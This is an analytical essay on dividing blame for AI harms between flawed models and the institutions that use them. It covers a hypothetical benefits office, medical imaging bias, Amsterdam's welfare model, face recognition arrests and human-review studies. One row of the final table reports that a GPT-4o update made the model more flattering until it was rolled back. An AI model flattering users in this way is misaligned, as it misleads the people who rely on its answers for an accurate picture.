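The technical share could be impossible to determine even if someone solved all these problems and had a complete record of every harm and full access to the models and the organisations.

Imagine that 10,000 people honestly claim a benefit and a model flags claims that look fraudulent. A flawed model wrongly flags 400 of them and a sound one 50. One office stops paying everyone the model flags. Another has a caseworker review each flag first, which prevents 90% of the wrongful cuts. The number of people who wrongly lose their benefit is:

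| | Office without review | Office with review |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model | 400 | 40 |
| Sound model | 50 | 5 |

In an office with the flawed model and no review, replacing the model would prevent 350 of the 400 wrongful cuts, or 87.5%. Adding review would prevent 360, or 90%. The percentages add up to 177.5% because many of the same people would benefit from either repair. If the 50 people whom the sound model flags are among the 400, the victims fall into four groups:

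- Either repair would have saved 315 people.
- Only a better model would have saved 35, whom the caseworker would have missed.
- Only review would have saved 45, whom even the sound model flags.
- Neither would have saved the remaining 5.

A researcher who has to give each of the 395 preventable cases one cause can defend a technical share as high as 89% or as low as 9%, depending on whether she assigns the 315 shared cases to the model or to the office. More data would not narrow this range, because she already knows everything about these cases. A rule such as "choose the most proximate cause" would produce a single figure, but only by assigning all the shared cases to one side.

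Real incidents can also have more than one necessary cause. Li and colleagues describe lawyers who submitted court documents containing information that a chatbot had made up. They recorded both the invention and the lawyers' failure to check it, and say the harm required both.

Epidemiologists call such factors component causes. In *Causes* (1976), Kenneth Rothman used the term for each member of a set of conditions that are together enough to produce a disease. Removing any one component prevents all the cases that the set would have produced. A common illustration is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can damage the brain of a child who eats ordinary protein. All of the damage depends on both the child's genes and the diet. Doctors prevent it by changing the diet, but that does not make the disorder less genetic.

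Rothman also pointed out that the apparent strength of a cause depends on how common the other causes it acts with are. The flawed model adds 350 wrongful cuts per 10,000 claimants in offices without review, but only 35 in offices with it. An auditor who studied only offices with review would conclude that the flaw hardly matters.

### Dividing the 395

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general objection to such shares in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), a paper on attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. He argued that if two men each lay bricks, counting the bricks shows how much of the wall each built. But it would be absurd to measure their shares by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks.

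Lewontin also explained why a statistical share describes a particular population and not the causes themselves. The share can change even when the model and the review work the same way. If every office in a country reviews its flags and only some use the flawed model, the model accounts for all the differences in harm between offices. If every office uses the model but only some review its flags, those differences are all due to review.

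It is still possible to divide the harm by adopting a rule. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953 for sharing the gains of people who work together. Applied here, it repairs the factors in every possible order and gives each factor the average of what its repair achieves:

$$\text{model} = \frac{350 + 35}{2} = 192.5 \qquad \text{office} = \frac{360 + 45}{2} = 202.5$$

Repairing the model first prevents 350 wrongful cuts, but repairing it after the office prevents only 35 more. Repairing the office first prevents 360, and repairing it after the model prevents 45 more. The averages are 192.5 for the model and 202.5 for the office, which add up to 395, so the rule attributes 49% of the excess harm to the model and 51% to the office. This is the same as assigning each side the cases that only its repair could have prevented and splitting the other 315 equally.

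The equal split is an assumption rather than a finding about the office. It gives equal weight to fixing the model first and adding review first, although a real office may be able to add review next week and have to wait two years for a new model. It takes a sound model with review as the standard, so it attributes the last five cases to neither the model nor the lack of review. It also counts every wrongful cut the same, whether the claimant loses a week's money or her home.

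The result also depends on how finely one divides the factors. Suppose review works only if the office has both a caseworker to check the flags and a rule that lets her overrule them. Counting these as two factors attributes 245 cases to the model and 75 each to the caseworker and the rule. The model's share rises from 49% to 62%, although the table of wrongful cuts is unchanged. This choice could matter a great deal in practice, because an institution usually has more parts that someone could list separately than a model does.

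Shapley's rule is useful when people need a consistent way to divide something, such as the cost of compensating the claimants. The table is more informative for choosing a repair. Unlike the split of 192.5 to 202.5, it shows that either repair alone would prevent most of the harm, and that the second would then prevent another 35 or 45 cases.

### Why people still name one cause

Investigators, journalists and the public still usually pick out one factor as "the" cause. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people tend to choose whatever was abnormal in the circumstances, or a deliberate human act. A house fire needs oxygen, but people blame the dropped cigarette because oxygen is always there. In a factory that keeps oxygen out of a process, they would blame a fire on an oxygen leak.

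What counts as abnormal depends on who is asking. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, an Indian farmer says that a drought caused a famine, while an international food agency blames the government for failing to store grain. They could agree on every fact and still name different causes, because the farmer compares this year with years of good rain and the agency compares this government with others that prepared for droughts. An engineer who compares a model with better models and a sociologist who compares an office with better-run offices can disagree in the same way about what caused a harm.

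Experiments support part of this account. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), discuss a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The designers meant only the black wire to touch it. When both wires do, people mostly say that the red wire caused the short circuit, although both were necessary. Nobody thinks a wire is morally guilty, so blame can't fully explain this tendency.

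The same tendency may explain some of the disagreement about AI harms. Raji and Dobbe regard the software failures in the Uber and Tesla crashes as predictable, so poor supervision stands out to them as the cause. Someone who expects a car on a public road to recognise a pedestrian will blame the software. As people get used to the mistakes of chatbots and self-driving cars, they may increasingly blame whoever relied on the systems, even if the failures stay the same.

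Hitchcock and Knobe think this way of choosing causes is generally useful, because the abnormal factor is often the best one to change. The red wire, for example, is the better one to change because the machine needs the black wire to touch the battery. But the habit can mislead in the case of the benefits office. Suppose the office has acted on every flag for 20 years, and wrongful cuts jump from 50 to 400 when it replaces a sound model with the flawed one. Everyone will call the new model the cause, and they will be right about what changed. But bringing back the old model would prevent 350 wrongful cuts, while adding the review that the office never had would prevent 360.

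## Does repairing the model or repairing the institution reduce the harm?

The nearest thing to an experiment on what causes these harms is when a real organisation changes something and sees whether the harm falls. It is usually a poor experiment, because the organisation often changes several things at once, rarely leaves a comparison group unchanged, and may measure only the model's test scores.

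### Removing demographic shortcuts from medical images

Networks trained on chest X-rays can predict a patient's age, sex and race from the scan far better than radiologists. A network that uses these traits as cues for disease may miss illness more often in some groups than in others. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers can remove such shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on scans from Boston, using six training methods, and tested them on other Boston scans and on scans from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

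Ordinary training produced large gaps. For example, the share of enlarged hearts that a model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Two of the other methods closed this gap with little change in AUROC. One gives extra weight during training to groups on which the model does badly. The other trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal representation of the scan, and penalises the first network when the prediction is correct.

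The test on the Boston scans was close to a proper experiment because the patients and the diagnostic task stayed the same, and ordinarily trained models served as a comparison. The result suggests that the way the models learned produced much of the gap. But the researchers measured errors on stored scans, so they could not tell whether any patient would have been better off.

The fairest models in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere. The researchers looked at 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic trait. Fairness in Boston predicted fairness at the other sites reasonably well in only eight of them, and in five, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. For example, a model trained in California wrongly declared ill men and women healthy about equally often there, but on the Boston scans this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for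 women and only 0.8 for men.

The repair still had some value at new sites. Models trained against the second network had the smallest gaps there on average, smaller than those of ordinarily trained models. Choosing a model only because its gap was smallest at the original hospital would be a mistake.

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that a model is not unfair just because it encodes a patient's demographic group. It concludes that no straightforward method guarantees similar treatment for patients with similar bodies but different demographic traits. It recommends balanced training, more scans from groups the model serves badly, and checks for biased labels.

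Newer, more general models have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading model trained on images and text underdiagnosed women, younger people and Black patients in five datasets from several countries. The gaps were larger than those of radiologists. Yang and colleagues say the FDA does not require outside testing, so a hospital can't count on anyone having checked for such gaps at a site like its own.

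### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam put unusual effort into making a model fair before using it. The city wanted to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation, so that it could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It gave journalists the model's code and ran their tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results.

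Staff could inspect how the model, called Smart Check, calculated its scores. It used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them a legally protected trait such as gender or ethnic background. A high score led to an investigation, not an automatic refusal. *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The existing process, in which staff chose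 whom to investigate, was also biased. Staff wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

The training data came from past investigations, so the model may have learned caseworkers' prejudices. The city tried to correct for this by changing how much each past case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among those that had not, it did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

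From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on every new application. Most of the biases reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but the chance that an investigation found a problem barely changed. In late November, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

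### Two readings of the pilot

The model screened every application, so the pilot had no comparison group selected by staff in the old way. The reversal might have come from the reweighting, a change in who applied that summer, or chance.

The extra investigations are easier to explain, because more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such data tends to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

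The result also depended on the definition of fairness. Among the applicants the original model flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly, so by this measure the model was harder on the Dutch. Reweighting closed the gap the city had chosen to measure but widened this one. The original model also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than everyone else, and reweighting increased that gap too.

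People involved in the project drew opposite lessons from it. The journalists' story, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, says that de Koning, a supporter, saw progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate, had informally advised the city for almost two years (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025, *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*). He saw a risk to people's rights that no technical adjustment could remove.

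Considerable evidence suggests that the repair was technically inadequate. The labels were partly subjective, the training cases were unlike the applicants, and the threshold was too low. A second attempt could have used labels from a random sample of applications and kept some applicants in the old process for comparison.

Even if that attempt had succeeded, it would not have answered de Zwart's objection. Officials who investigate an applicant can demand bank statements and visit her home, and someone may reasonably object to being investigated because of a statistical score. But staff already chose people for the same investigations, with biases of their own, so abandoning the model didn't end that harm. Benefit recipients seem to share some of his doubts. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased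 their trust in AI decisions.

### Better face recognition and continuing wrongful arrests

Developers have improved the face recognition software that police use, and at least one city has changed the rules for using it. An officer uploads a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, and the software searches a database of mug shots or driving-licence photographs for similar faces.

NIST (2018), the US government's standards agency, reports that when the right person's photograph was in the database, the software failed to return it in 5% of searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. Wrongful arrests begin with a different error, in which the software returns someone else's photograph, so these figures don't show how much the risk of a wrongful arrest has fallen.

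Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, explains that a system can either report only faces whose similarity score passes a threshold or list the most similar faces, whatever their scores, for an investigator to review. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on that list is innocent of the crime. Grother, who works at NIST, describes large and lasting gains in accuracy, but only for images of adequate quality. Very low-resolution images can produce high scores for the wrong person.

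A threshold reduces the problem but may not remove it. Suppose software wrongly matches two different people in three of every 100,000 comparisons, the overall rate NIST uses in one of its tests. If it compares a suspect separately with each of 250,000 mug shots, it will produce 7.5 false matches on average.

NIST found in 2019 that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, one possible reason is that developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups. More varied training images might therefore make the error rates more equal. But false matches occur mainly because two people look alike, which better training data can't change.

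Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match. The arrests took place between February 2019 and August 2025, all after NIST's 2018 results. One of those arrested, a woman from Tennessee, spent six months in jail. She claims that police in North Dakota had no other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*).

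These cases do not prove that better software failed to help. Nobody knows how many searches police run, so wrongful arrests per search may have fallen a great deal while the number of searches rose. Some departments may also use old software. An expert quoted in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) said that no one had independently tested the technology's accuracy in real police use, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

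### Evidence that police did not look for

The Washington Post obtained detailed records from 23 police departments. Fifteen of them had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence linking the person to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. The newspaper could study only departments that kept and released detailed records, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

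In one case near St. Louis, a detective used facial recognition software to search for a man who had attacked a security guard. The image was blurred, and a hood and surgical mask partly covered the attacker's face. Officers put one of the people the software suggested into a photo line-up. The guard, who had a brain injury and said he remembered little, first pointed to someone else, but chose the suspect found through the software after a detective prompted him. The suspect spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. Prosecutors dropped the charges after a judge rejected the identification.

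A line-up is not independent evidence when software has chosen the suspect. The software searches for people who resemble the culprit, so a witness who picks the same person may only be noticing the same resemblance. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups.

Better software would probably have prevented many of the arrests, since police had no other reason to suspect these people. It could not have helped a man in Miami, whom the software correctly identified in a bank's video, because the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer. Officers could have cleared him by checking the time of his transaction. The Washington Post concluded that basic police work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos, would probably have ruled out most of the wrongly arrested people.

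Written warnings have been a weak remedy. The ACLU of Maryland says that in most of the known cases, police had received a warning not to rely on a face recognition match alone. Courts may give such warnings more force. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest, and allowed a man to sue the detective who arrested him, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The man says the department's own policy already treated matches only as leads.

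### Detroit's new rules

In 2019, Detroit adopted a policy that a facial recognition match was only a lead and that an analyst and a supervisor had to approve it. In February 2023, its police still wrongly arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was not visibly pregnant.

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams over a theft from a watch shop, and his lawsuit led to stricter rules on face recognition. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its practices. Police can no longer put someone in a line-up because of a face recognition match unless they also have independent and reliable evidence. They also can't seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) adds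 that officers must receive training, that defence lawyers must be told when police used face recognition, and that a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that Detroit police used face recognition 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025. The 2025 count was 91% lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department attributes the drop to the new rules. It also says it has spent nothing on face recognition since 2022, so a newly bought product probably doesn't explain the drop.

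The effect on wrongful arrests is much less certain. Yu and Wessler list none in Detroit after the settlement, but only three in the roughly seven years before it, so a gap of nearly two years could easily be chance. The department has no figures on how many searches led to arrests. It had completed an audit of its past cases by March 2026 but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

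If the rules have prevented wrongful arrests, they may have done so mainly by discouraging searches, not by making officers investigate matches more carefully. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. There is no estimate of how many crimes Detroit police might have solved with the searches they no longer run.

### The human reviewer

Detroit's rules require evidence from outside the software. The more common institutional repair is to have a person check the software's output. A trained state examiner did this in Williams's case, looking through hundreds of possible matches and picking his photograph.

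In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies ask, so the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit that case for public review before they adopt the algorithm.

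Some experiments strongly support his pessimism. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

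Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before and after seeing AI advice. The advice changed their answer about whether the share was above 25% in only 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38. Those 38 are 7% of all assessments, but would be a higher proportion of the assessments in which the advice was wrong.

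A reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI answer might have made the same mistake alone, so without a comparison group the AI can seem responsible for every such error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who saw an incorrect AI diagnosis with doctors who did not see the AI's answer. The first group gave the same incorrect diagnosis in 57% of cases and the second group in 40%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

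Several conditions affect how well people review:

- **Presentation:** In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors followed a wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses, but only 25% to 31% of the time when it gave its standard answer.
- **Effort:** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra work.
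- **Expertise and stakes:** *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies with stronger effects had used online workers with little reason to care about the answer.
- **Explanations:** These do not reliably help. *From model failure to system harm* cites an experiment with 457 clinicians in which a biased AI reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations based on the images gave no significant protection.

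People can also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at the US military academy rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a research review, reports that judges often overrule algorithms and that some do better than the algorithm. But in one study of sentencing, departures from the algorithm's advice were linked to longer sentences for Black people. How often reviewers disagree with a model therefore doesn't measure how well they correct it.

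Which repair looks better can depend on how well caseworkers review the model's decisions. In the imaginary benefits office, a caseworker prevented 90% of wrongful cuts. If caseworkers instead missed 57% of the model's errors, as the doctors in the simulated consultations did, review would leave 228 of the 400 wrongful cuts, while replacing the model would leave 50.

### The repairs compared

The table adds three repairs from medicine and chatbots to those above. "Stayed the same" means that nobody has reported a change, because outsiders can't always tell what else an organisation changed.

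| Repair | What changed | What stayed the same | What happened | What it suggests about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing demographic shortcuts from X-ray models | Training method | Scans and diagnostic task | Gaps closed in Boston but often not elsewhere | Training caused much of the gap in Boston; differences between sites also matter |
| Reweighting Amsterdam's model | Weight of each past case | Past cases and the facts used | Gap shrank on old applications, then reversed in the pilot | Unclear, because the pilot had no comparison group |
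| New target for the care-management algorithm | Prediction target | Patients' records and the rest of the model | Black patients' excess illness at equal scores fell by 84% | The target caused most of the disparity in scores |
| Second Epic sepsis model | The whole model | Patients | It ranked patients better than version 1, even before doctors' first orders | The first model's design limited its accuracy; the effect on deaths is unknown |
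| GPT-4o rollback | Every change in the update | The product and its users | The earlier, less flattering model returned | The update caused the problem, but no one isolated which part |
| Better face recognition | Software | Unknown | Failed searches fell in tests; wrongful arrests continued | Better software was not enough, but it may have helped |
| Detroit's 2024 rules | Evidence needed for line-ups and warrants | Software | Searches fell by 91% from 2023 to 2025 | Rules affect how often police search; the effect on wrongful arrests is unproven |
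| Human review in experiments | Whether a person checks the advice | The model's errors | Reviewers caught most errors in some studies and few in others | A reviewer can be a missing safeguard, but adding one may not restore it |
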